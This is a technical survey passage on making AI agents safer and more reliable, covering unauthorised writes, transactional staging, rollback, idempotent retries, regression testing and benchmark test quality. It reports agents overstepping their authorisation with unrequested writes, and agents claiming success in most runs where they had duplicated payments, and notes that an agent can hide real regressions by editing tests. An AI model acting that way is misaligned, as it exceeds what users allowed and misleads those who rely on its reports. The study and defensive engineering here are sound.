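Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they caused damage. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorised writes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 reached it in 88.1% and made unauthorised writes in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised writes, 5.5%, partly because it left some tasks unfinished. On 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, it asked a question instead of acting, more than any other model. Damage was about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

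The results depend on who decides what counts as authorised. In one task, the agent has to reply to a client's email complaint. Four of the 11 models also commented on the linked internal ticket, which the benchmark counts as damage but some employers would welcome. Three people judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's labels. They reached no clear majority on 28 of them, and answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78 writes and accepted the remaining six, which the benchmark had flagged, so the benchmark is somewhat too strict. ToolEmu uses a language model to judge the risk instead of a list of authorised writes.

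Instructions can reduce the damage. When instructed to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named, three models made 52–71% fewer unauthorised writes, but their success rates fell by 13 to 17 points. Part of that drop is probably due to the test design, because nobody answers the agent's questions. Telling the agent to list its planned writes first lowered success rates by at most 7 points, but the reduction in damage was statistically significant for only one model.

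### Holding actions back

A harness can handle a failed check in three ways. It can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. It can keep the action from taking effect until validation has finished. Or it can run a compensating action, which reverses the effect of the original one, such as by re-creating a deleted record. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more research on storing and retrieving that state than on recovering it.

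Cordon, a system described by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treats a whole task as one transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. When the agent edits a file, Cordon applies the edit to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own edits there, but the real files stay unchanged. When the agent sends a message, Cordon puts it in an outbox. At the end, Cordon examines everything together and either commits it, by updating the real files and sending the messages, or discards it. The commit rule is

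commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

In Cordon, a transaction may commit only if it satisfies the combined constraints of the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. Its outside effects must also still be waiting in the outbox, and Cordon must be able to reverse its file writes and deletions.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call looks reasonable. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so at commit time it can detect that the message derives from a file containing a secret.

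In a test on 45 workflows that each contained a violation, an unprotected agent let every violation take effect. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon looks for, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar risks. Since every workflow contained a violation, the test also doesn't measure how often Cordon blocks correct work. On subsets of ordinary benchmarks, the success rate with Cordon added stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench and went from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench, which suggests that Cordon rarely blocks correct work.

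Cordon reduced average task time by about a quarter, excluding time spent waiting for approvals. With that time included, tasks took 22.7% longer when the user approved every request. They took 7.5% less time when the user rejected the risky requests, because those runs ended early.

Cordon also restored files more completely than Git, the version control system many coding agents rely on. In 15 trials, the agent took a bad step, the harness undid it, and a test checked whether work could continue. Work could continue in all 15 trials with Cordon but in none with Git's ordinary restore command, which left a median of 73 differences because it ignores untracked files. A Git reset that also deletes untracked files worked in 12 trials but failed when the bad step had changed file permissions.

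Staging works less well when the agent needs the result of an outside action to continue. For example, an agent can't give a customer a booking number while the booking request is still in the outbox. Cordon also covers only tools whose effects it can observe. It either blocks other tools or records that they are outside its protection.

### Reversing changes in a remote database

A harness can copy the files and running programs on its own machine, but it usually can't copy a remote service. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines local checkpoints with compensating actions. The agent's requests to a remote database go through a proxy that records how to reverse each one. The proxy saves the affected rows before a deletion or update, and it saves the identifiers of new rows after an insertion so that it can delete them later. It runs these extra steps and the original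 request as one database transaction, and it refuses to run any request it can't reverse.

To go back to a checkpoint, Planarian reverses the database changes made since the checkpoint, newest first, and then restores the local files and programs. If an agent changed a room's capacity from 10 to 12 and then to 15, reversing the newest change first returns it to 12 and then to 10. Reversing the oldest first would leave the capacity at 12, because the last step would undo the change from 12 to 15.

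The method assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If a colleague set the capacity to 18 after the agent's edits, reversing those edits would erase the colleague's change. The working version supports only SQL databases, and each new kind of service needs its own rules for reversing requests.

Making a checkpoint after every tool call with Planarian added about 1% to the completion time of nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full copies. It added less than 3% on software build tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks that included undoing the changes. Guo and colleagues measured these times by replaying recorded calls, so the results don't show whether agents do better work with checkpoints. The paper's headline improvement of up to 15 times is in the score in a Mario game, where the agent could return to an earlier point after losing.

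### Going back and trying again

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents complete more work if they can undo their own mistakes. The harness saves a checkpoint of the agent's files and conversation before each of the model's decisions. When the agent thinks it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

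In one task, the agent had to repair a software library for FITS, a format for astronomical images, and catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately broken test files that it had to leave unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. Without a way to undo this, it made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. When the harness restarted the task after each failure, the agent lost its repairs every time and failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, used the right setting and finished the task.

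Across 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Removing parts of the method shows how much each one matters:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

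Restoring only the conversation was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent then works from a description of the files that no longer matches what is on disk. Restoring both the conversation and the files without a note was also worse than not rewinding, presumably because the agent repeats the same mistake.

The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues built the other 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. After every submission, the agents were also told the first unmet requirement on a hidden checklist. Agents don't usually get this help, so in daily use an agent may not know that it should go back.

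Restoring a checkpoint doesn't help if the agent then follows the same bad plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model classified 35 of them as failures that restoring the agent's state would have been enough to fix. It classified 56 as failures caused by the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, where the restored agent would have started from the same fault. These classifications come from one model, and nobody reran the tasks to test them. AgentRewind's notes may help with faulty plans, but not if the task description is wrong.

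### Payments and emails

AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the agent's own folder of files, and checkpoints in general can't restore other people's systems. If an agent pays an invoice and the harness then restores yesterday's checkpoint, the agent's record of the payment disappears but the money is still gone. A refund is a new payment that may arrive days later, and it doesn't reverse an overdraft fee the first payment caused. An email is harder to undo because the recipient may already have read it, and the best the agent can do is send a correction. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) traces many failures of this kind to effects that become visible or irreversible before the larger task has finished.

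Restoring a checkpoint can even make things worse, because the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay the invoice again. To prevent this, the harness has to keep its log of outside actions separate from the checkpoint and check it before each new payment.

### Retrying without paying twice

An agent can also pay twice by retrying a payment when it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. Suppose it sends a payment request and gets no reply before the time limit. The service may never have processed the request, may have made the payment but failed to get its reply through, or may still be working on it. The agent gets the same timeout in all three cases.

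Checking before retrying does not always prevent a duplicate action. Suppose a payment request times out, and ten seconds later the agent checks the list of payments, finds nothing and pays again. If the first request goes through 80 seconds later, the supplier receives two payments. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no strategy based only on checking can rule this out. If the first request was lost, the agent must eventually send it again to complete the task. If the first request is still delayed at that point, the agent has seen the same evidence as if it were lost, so it also sends the request again.

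The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the agent's software attaches to the request and reuses in every retry. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original receipt for any repeat. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes an implementation in which the service saves the key and the effect in a single database transaction. A duplicate that arrives while the first request is still running waits for it to finish. If the first request succeeds, the service returns that request's receipt for the duplicate. If it fails, the duplicate can run.

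The following table, adapted from Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gives the number of payments that result when a check finds none:

| What the agent does | The first request failed | The first request is still running | The payment exists but the list is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the same identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a new identifier or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
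| Doesn't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the same identifier results in one payment in every case. Liu and colleagues consider any other retry justified only if the agent has proof that the first attempt has ended, had no effect and can't have one later. By this standard, an agent that retries without the same identifier or this proof has made a mistake even if it pays only once.

Li measured how often agents duplicate actions in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, the strongest models usually checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. Offering identifiers for every action that changes something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, because agents used them in 98% of runs. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had either sent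 the first request without an identifier or changed the identifier for the retry.

Waiting before checking works if the service guarantees a maximum request time, but few services do. In tests where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour of waiting per run was less effective than identifiers. Automatic retries by the harness lowered the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once, from 72% to 50%.

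Agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something, so an agent's own report doesn't help in finding duplicates. The harness can find duplicate payments with a postcondition that counts the payments for an invoice, as long as it repeats the check after any slow requests have had time to finish.

Weaker models more often make the opposite mistake and leave the work undone. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models tasks in which a key action, such as a refund, returned an unclear status like "pending". When the action had taken effect, the models completed 67 of 180 runs, close to the 70 of 180 they completed with clear replies. When it had not, they completed only 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply appeared, the agent did not successfully check the result or retry the action.

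The harness should create and store the identifiers itself, because models don't handle them reliably. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid identifier and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid one in 10 of 40 decisions when they labeled the invalid one "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they labeled it "Alternative key string". Two stronger versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time. A model may also change the request slightly when it retries, and payment services such as Stripe reject a reused identifier if the request details differ. A harness can avoid this by saving the original request and resending it unchanged.

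Li found that exactly-once success reached 99% when every service accepted identifiers and software outside the model attached them. But services keep identifiers for a limited time, stated as 24 hours in Liu and colleagues' test. After that, the same identifier no longer prevents a second payment, so before retrying, the harness needs confirmation from the service or a person that the first payment failed.

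## Regression tests on an agent's code changes

Most software projects have a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare its output with the expected result. Developers can run the suite to check an agent's edits for regressions.

### Sorting tests by their results

Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar program that deletes a whole series when the user cancels one meeting. The harness runs the tests on the original code, applies the agent's patch (its set of edits) and runs the same tests again.

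| Test | Before | After | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one occurrence | Fails | Passes | The agent fixed the bug |
| Cancel a whole series | Passes | Fails | Regression |
| List this week's meetings | Passes | Passes | The agent didn't break this |
| Send an invitation | Fails | Fails | No information about regressions |

The first test is fail-to-pass, meaning that it should start passing. The second and third are pass-to-pass, meaning that they must keep passing. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects, assign these labels using the patch that the project's own developers wrote. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, define the two groups in the same way. If S₀ is the code before the developers' patch and S₁ the code after it, then

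fail-to-pass: T(S₀) = Fail and T(S₁) = Pass

pass-to-pass: T(S₀) = T(S₁) = Pass.

The agent solves the task if its version of the code passes every test in both groups. The labels depend on the developers' patch because a correct change can make an old test fail. A test that fails after that patch belongs to neither group, so it doesn't count against the agent. In daily use there is no such patch, so someone has to decide whether a newly failing test reveals a bug or checks for behaviour that was supposed to change.

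There are usually many more pass-to-pass tests than fail-to-pass tests. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents developed seven open-source projects through a series of tasks. The average task had 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests.

### Two regression rates

The regression rate per test is the share of all pass-to-pass tests that the agent's patches broke. The regression rate per patch is the share of patches that broke at least one. Suppose two agents each write ten patches, and each patch has 100 pass-to-pass tests:

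| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tests | One in every patch | All 100 in one patch, none in the others |
| Rate per test | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Rate per patch | 10 / 10 = 100% | 1 / 10 = 10% |

Agent A is ten times better by the first measure and ten times worse by the second. Many developers would prefer agent B, because a patch that fails every test is hard to overlook and the cause may be a single mistake, such as a syntax error in a file that all the tests import. The rate per test also gives more weight to projects with large test suites.

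### Tests that pass and fail at random

Flaky tests pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, for example because they depend on timing or a network connection. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. At the 1.5% rate, a project with 1,000 tests can expect about 15 failures unrelated to the latest edit.

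The usual remedy is to rerun a failing test. Google let developers mark a test as flaky, which then counted as failed only after three failures in a row. If a test fails at random 10% of the time, this rule lowers its false alarm rate to 0.1%. But it also hides bugs that appear only sometimes. If a bug makes the test fail on half of its runs, the rule misses it seven times out of eight. Confirming a failure also takes longer, up to 45 minutes for a 15-minute test. Google also removed the flakiest tests from the required set until someone fixed them. Micco warns that removing them can hide a real timing bug in the code.

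Benchmark developers filter out most flaky tests beforehand, often by running each test several times. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 evaluations of agents' patches six times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent results. Another 23 consistently disagreed with the original verdict. In seven of these, the benchmark's list of required tests had changed. In nine, the tests needed a website, and the new runs had no network access. The other seven disagreements had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine.

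Differences in the environment therefore caused more disagreement than randomness did. A harness should run the tests in the same environment before and after a patch. Otherwise, a missing network connection can look like a regression.

Agents may also add flaky tests of their own. *Beyond Test Presence*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, used static analysis to look for risky patterns, which suggest but don't prove that a test is flaky. The rate was 0.435 for tests that agents wrote and 0.301 for tests that people wrote. Random values and careless use of files explained much of the gap.

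### Choosing which tests to run

A large test suite can take too long to run after every edit. Test selection means running only the tests that the edit could affect. One method is to record which code each test executes and, after an edit, run the tests that executed the edited code.

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a harness for agents that make existing code faster. After each patch, the harness ran the selected tests and returned any failures to the agent. It ran 66–99% fewer tests than the full suite on one benchmark, GSO, and 47–98% fewer on another, SWE-fficiency-Lite. With GPT-5.1, adding the test results to feedback on speed raised the share of correct patches from 91.2% to 96.1% on GSO and from 80% to 93% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. On GSO, however, the share of patches that matched a human expert's speed-up fell from 29.4% to 20.6%. It rose to 39.2%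 when the agent also received data on which parts of the code were slow.

TDAD (Test-Driven Agentic Development) selects tests without running them first (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, *TDAD*, 2026). It parses a Python project and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. The links show which file contains each function, which functions call which others, which files import which others, which classes inherit from which others and which tests cover which code. TDAD infers the links between tests and code mainly from file names and locations, so it would connect `test_calendar.py` with `calendar.py`.

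When a file changes, TDAD looks for tests with four kinds of connection to it and gives each test a score:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence.

The weight depends on the kind of connection, and the confidence on how reliable that kind of link is. The default values give these scores:

| Connection | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test directly covers the changed code | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
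| The test depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| The test reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

If a test has several connections, TDAD keeps the highest score. It gives high priority to tests that score at least 0.8 and low priority to those below 0.5. By default, it selects at most 50 tests. Alonso and colleagues chose the values by judgement and later refined them by having an agent try out changes to the tool.

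The agent receives a text file, `test_map.txt`, in which each line links a source file to a test file, so it doesn't need to read the graph. It also receives short instructions to fix the bug, search the file for related tests, run them and repair any failures. After editing `calendar.py`, for example, it could run `grep calendar.py test_map.txt`. TDAD only reads the code, so it can miss connections that arise at run time, such as calls to dynamically selected functions.

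### How much TDAD helped

Alonso and colleagues tested TDAD on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent used Qwen3-Coder 30B, with its weights stored at low precision (four bits) so that the model could run on consumer hardware. In a third condition, the agent had instructions to write tests before code, but no list of existing tests to check.

| Result | No extra instructions | "Write tests first" | TDAD |
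|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

TDAD lowered the regression rate per test by 70%, but most of the difference comes from two tasks. They account for 402 of the 562 tests that the agent broke without extra instructions. In one, the agent broke all 322 tests without TDAD and 12 with it. In the other, it broke all 80 tests without TDAD and produced no patch with it, so there was nothing to test.

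The increase to 9.94% has a similar explanation. Four patches that failed every test account for 683 of the 799 broken tests. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe regressions, including all the ones above. Without these five tasks, the rates per test are 1.8% with no extra instructions, 1.6% with "write tests first" and 1.7% with TDAD.

Preventing a patch that breaks everything is useful, but the counts of such patches (three, five and one) are too small to show that the instructions made a difference.

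The regression rate per patch rose from 30.2% without TDAD to 33.3% with it, because the agent produced fewer patches while the number with a regression barely changed. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent held back when the list showed a high risk, and they prefer the rate per test because it reflects how severe a regression is. But the evaluation leaves out tasks without a patch, so an agent can also break fewer tests by giving up more often.

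A second trial used a different model on 25 tasks. The agent solved eight with TDAD and six without it, but broke no tests in either condition, so the trial doesn't show whether TDAD prevents regressions.

The results for "write tests first" may not apply to larger models either. The small model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, was only 32,000 tokens. Alonso and colleagues think the long instructions took up space the model needed for code, and that the agent attempted bigger changes without knowing which tests were at risk.

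### Tests that pass but are out of date

Tests can only detect regressions if they describe what the code is now supposed to do. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, studied whether agents can keep tests up to date. One of their examples comes from jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. Its developers changed how it indents links and similar elements when it prints a page, which affected the tests in three ways:

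- Some tests broke because they expected the old indentation.
- A test called `unwrap` became stale. It still passed, but only because it removed line breaks before comparing the output, so it couldn't detect wrong indentation. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted text.
- No test covered the new rule, so the developers added the missing one.

Shang and colleagues collected 314 code changes from ten Java projects. They gave agents the new code with the old tests and asked them to update the tests. They then measured how closely the agents' choice of tests to change or add matched the developers' choice. The average F1 score was 60% for breaking tests, 53% for missing tests and 36% for stale tests.

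Seven combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 45.7% and 49.4% overall. The agents typically ran the tests and repaired whatever failed. This works for breaking tests but not for stale tests, because they don't fail.

The agents' instructions warned that passing tests were not enough and suggested measuring coverage, the share of the changed code that the tests execute. Coverage would not reveal the problem with `unwrap`, though, because a test can execute the new code without checking the part of the output that changed.

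The scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat. An agent gets no credit for updating a different test from the one the developers chose, even if its test checks the new behaviour equally well.

A breaking test raises a false alarm about a correct change, while a stale test can miss a regression. For example, `unwrap` would have kept passing even if a later edit had ruined the indentation. An agent can silence a false alarm by updating the test, but it can also hide a real regression that way. Shang and colleagues told their agents that the code was correct and that they could not change it, so the agents never had to decide whether the code or the test was wrong.

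They also tried a simple program that selected every test whose file imported a changed class and whose code called something that had changed. It found 66.1% of the affected tests, more than any agent did, and 59.1% of the stale tests, while the agents averaged 42.2% of the stale tests. But only 2% of the tests it selected needed attention. The third of the affected tests that it missed depended less directly on the changed code. TDAD might find more of these because it follows longer chains of calls. Even so, a developer who relies on test selection should still run the whole suite before accepting a patch.

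### Regressions over many changes

Agents break working code more often than results on single tasks suggest. In each of the 100 tasks in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents start with an old version of a Python project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) newer. They have up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them.

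Most of the 20 models completed fewer than 25% of the tasks without a regression in any round. Only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. For 12 of the models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds.

However, Chen and colleagues did not let the agents run tests. The harness ran the tests between rounds, so an agent could not find a regression before handing over its work. A task also counts as having a regression even if the agent fixed it in the next round. Agents that test their own edits would probably do better.

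The agents in *SWE-Milestone* could run tests, and they still broke a lot. The benchmark measures precision, which is

(tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

If an agent fixes 17 tests and breaks 30, its precision is 18/48, or 37.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 37.8%. The overall score combines precision with the share of required tests that the agent fixed. Models scored over 80% when each task started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. They kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but their unrepaired regressions accumulated.

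Models that tested a moderate amount scored higher than both GPT-5.2-Codex, which rarely ran tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran them very often. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without testing had the worst results. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much testing is best.

Pan and colleagues provide more recent figures, from October 2026, for five coding systems using GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents worked on sequences of three tasks from real projects, with hidden tests for each task. When they started from the developers' code, which passed all the earlier tests, they solved about 45.6% of the second and third tasks, but only 33.6% while keeping all the earlier tests passing. About a quarter of the patches that solved a new task therefore made at least one earlier test fail. The agents could not run these tests, so the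 rate might be lower in a project whose own tests cover the same behaviour.

When the agents built on their own work instead, 68% of the later tasks started from code that already failed an earlier test. Some of these failures were regressions, but others remained because the agent had never solved the earlier task. Only 1.9% of these tasks ended with every test passing. On the same tasks, the agents solved the new problem 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

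*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that regressions made up 31% of new failures in its 20-request chains. Most of these regressions were in behaviour that the agent had built itself.

Pan and colleagues found that agent-written code that passed the earlier tests was no harder for agents to build on than developers' code. Agents starting from it solved the next task and kept the earlier tests passing 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when they started from developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents check that all earlier tests pass before treating a change as complete.

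## What a passing test suite does not show

A correct patch should pass every test of a real requirement, but an incorrect patch can pass them all too. Researchers in automatic program repair call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if it does what the software is supposed to do on every valid input. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a decade of work on the difference between plausible and correct patches. In some early experiments that repaired the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

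### Code and inputs that the tests never try

Django, a Python web framework, has a function called `escape()` that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in escaped text into links. One SWE-bench task changes the format that `escape()` produces, so `urlize()` has to change too. A coding agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the tests checked the output of `escape()` but never ran the path through `urlize()`. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a fix can be incomplete without failing a test. Measuring how much of Trae's patch the tests executed would not have revealed the fault, because it was in a function that the patch did not change.

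Tests can also run a faulty line without the input that makes it fail. In another Django task, the program must pass a database password to a second program through an environment variable, which must be text, so the developers converted the password with `str(passwd)`. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 agent patches that left out the conversion. They all passed because the tests used only text passwords, such as "secret". A password stored as a number would have caused an error.

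### Assertions that are too weak

An assertion is the line in a test that compares a result with the expected one. A test can run the right code on the right input and still miss a fault because its assertion checks too little. Django's `Paginator` splits a long list into pages, and one task requires a loop over it to produce `Page` objects instead of plain lists. The test converts each result to a list and compares the contents, so it passes even if the loop still produces plain lists. Code that reads a page's number would then fail. The `unwrap` test in jsoup had the same weakness because it removed line breaks before comparing the output.

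### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing plants faults in code to measure whether a test suite can detect them. A tool makes a small change to working code, creating a mutant, and runs the tests. The suite detects the mutant if any test fails; otherwise the mutant survives and points to a gap in the tests.

Suppose a calendar program accepts only meetings of at least 15 minutes:

```python
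def can_book(minutes):
    return minutes >= 15
```

It has two tests, one checking that the function allows 30 minutes and one checking that it refuses 5. Together they execute every line.

| Mutant | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return True` | Allowed | Allowed (wrong) | Detected |
| `return minutes < 15` | Refused (wrong) | Allowed (wrong) | Detected |
| `return minutes > 15` | Allowed | Refused | Survives |
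| `return minutes > 14` | Allowed | Refused | Survives |

A third test with exactly 15 minutes would detect the mutant `minutes > 15`. No test can detect `minutes > 14` if durations are whole numbers, because this mutant behaves exactly like the original. Testers have to remove such equivalent mutants, or the suite will look weaker than it is.

Li and colleagues built a tool, PROBE, that applies this idea to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It altered the developers' patches in 32 standard ways and had GPT-5-mini write versions that looked plausible but were wrong. In 385 tasks (77%), at least one altered patch passed every test. GPT-5-mini's versions did so in 380 tasks, compared with only 50 for the standard changes. More than half of the altered patches that passed changed a condition, as in the calendar example.

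Li and colleagues examined 77 of these tasks by hand and attributed 55.8% of the gaps to too few inputs, 19.5% to paths that no test ran, 16.9% to weak assertions and the remaining 7.8% to an unrealistically clean test environment. The 77% may include some equivalent mutants that were not filtered out. It also doesn't measure how often agents submit wrong patches, since the errors a suite misses may not appear in any agent's patch.

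### How many accepted patches are wrong

To estimate that, both teams wrote new tests to close the gaps and used them to retest patches that had already passed. PROBE keeps a new test only if the developers' patch passes it and at least one surviving variant fails it. The developers' patch must still pass after the tool rewrites it without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables. This left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. Of the patches from ten leading agents that had previously been accepted, 329 failed the new tests, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

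SWE-ABS first adds tests for relevant lines that no test has run, then has a model write wrong patches and adds tests that reject them. Yu and colleagues applied it to 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents and rejected 2,184 (19.8%). Five agents appear in the detailed results of both studies:

| Agent | Original score | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
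| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

The corrected scores differ by 6 to 10 points depending on whose tests are used, so neither study gives a definitive error rate. SWE-ABS strengthened more tasks, but Yu and colleagues found that its new tests for 53 tasks were too strict because they depended on details of the developers' patches, and they corrected those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. PROBE filters its tests more heavily and probably misses more incorrect patches. Li and colleagues checked 66 of its rejections by hand and judged the patches invalid, though they describe one case as ambiguous.

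Earlier estimates of how many passing patches are wrong varied even more widely. Li and colleagues cite a study that found 29.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. UTBoost, a 2025 method that had a model write extra tests, strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks and rejected about 1% of the accepted patches in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

In SWE-ABS, adding tests based on deliberately wrong patches lowered scores more than adding tests for lines that had not run. The first batch of tests lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Tests for the lines that had not run increased the drop to 11.3 points, and tests based on wrong patches then increased it to 14.6. Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor to SWE-bench on which the best agent scored 45.9%, the average drop was 16.5 points.

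### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. In one Django task, a date-selection widget crashes when someone submits an extremely large year. The agent is told only to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the widget returns the text "0-0-0". An agent that makes the widget return the submitted values, as it already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the task. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call such tests overspecified.

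Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both judged that some reasonable fix would fail. For 206 tasks, earlier evidence already showed whether they were overspecified. The method flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the others. It also flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The 206 tasks were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

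The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified on average, and 88% of the unflagged ones. To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests wherever they required something the description left open. The loosened tests still had to fail on the original code and accept both the developers' patch and the patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

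Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests in 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. Counting them all as correct would give each of the top 30 agents 33 to 60 more tasks, or up to 12 points, which is an upper limit on the gain.

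A published score can therefore be too high on some tasks and too low on others. The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because strengthening or loosening the tests changes which agents rank highest.

### What maintainers reject

Even a patch that fixes the problem may be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.)

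That figure already allows for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, scores based on maintainers' decisions were 24.2 points below the test scores with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it.

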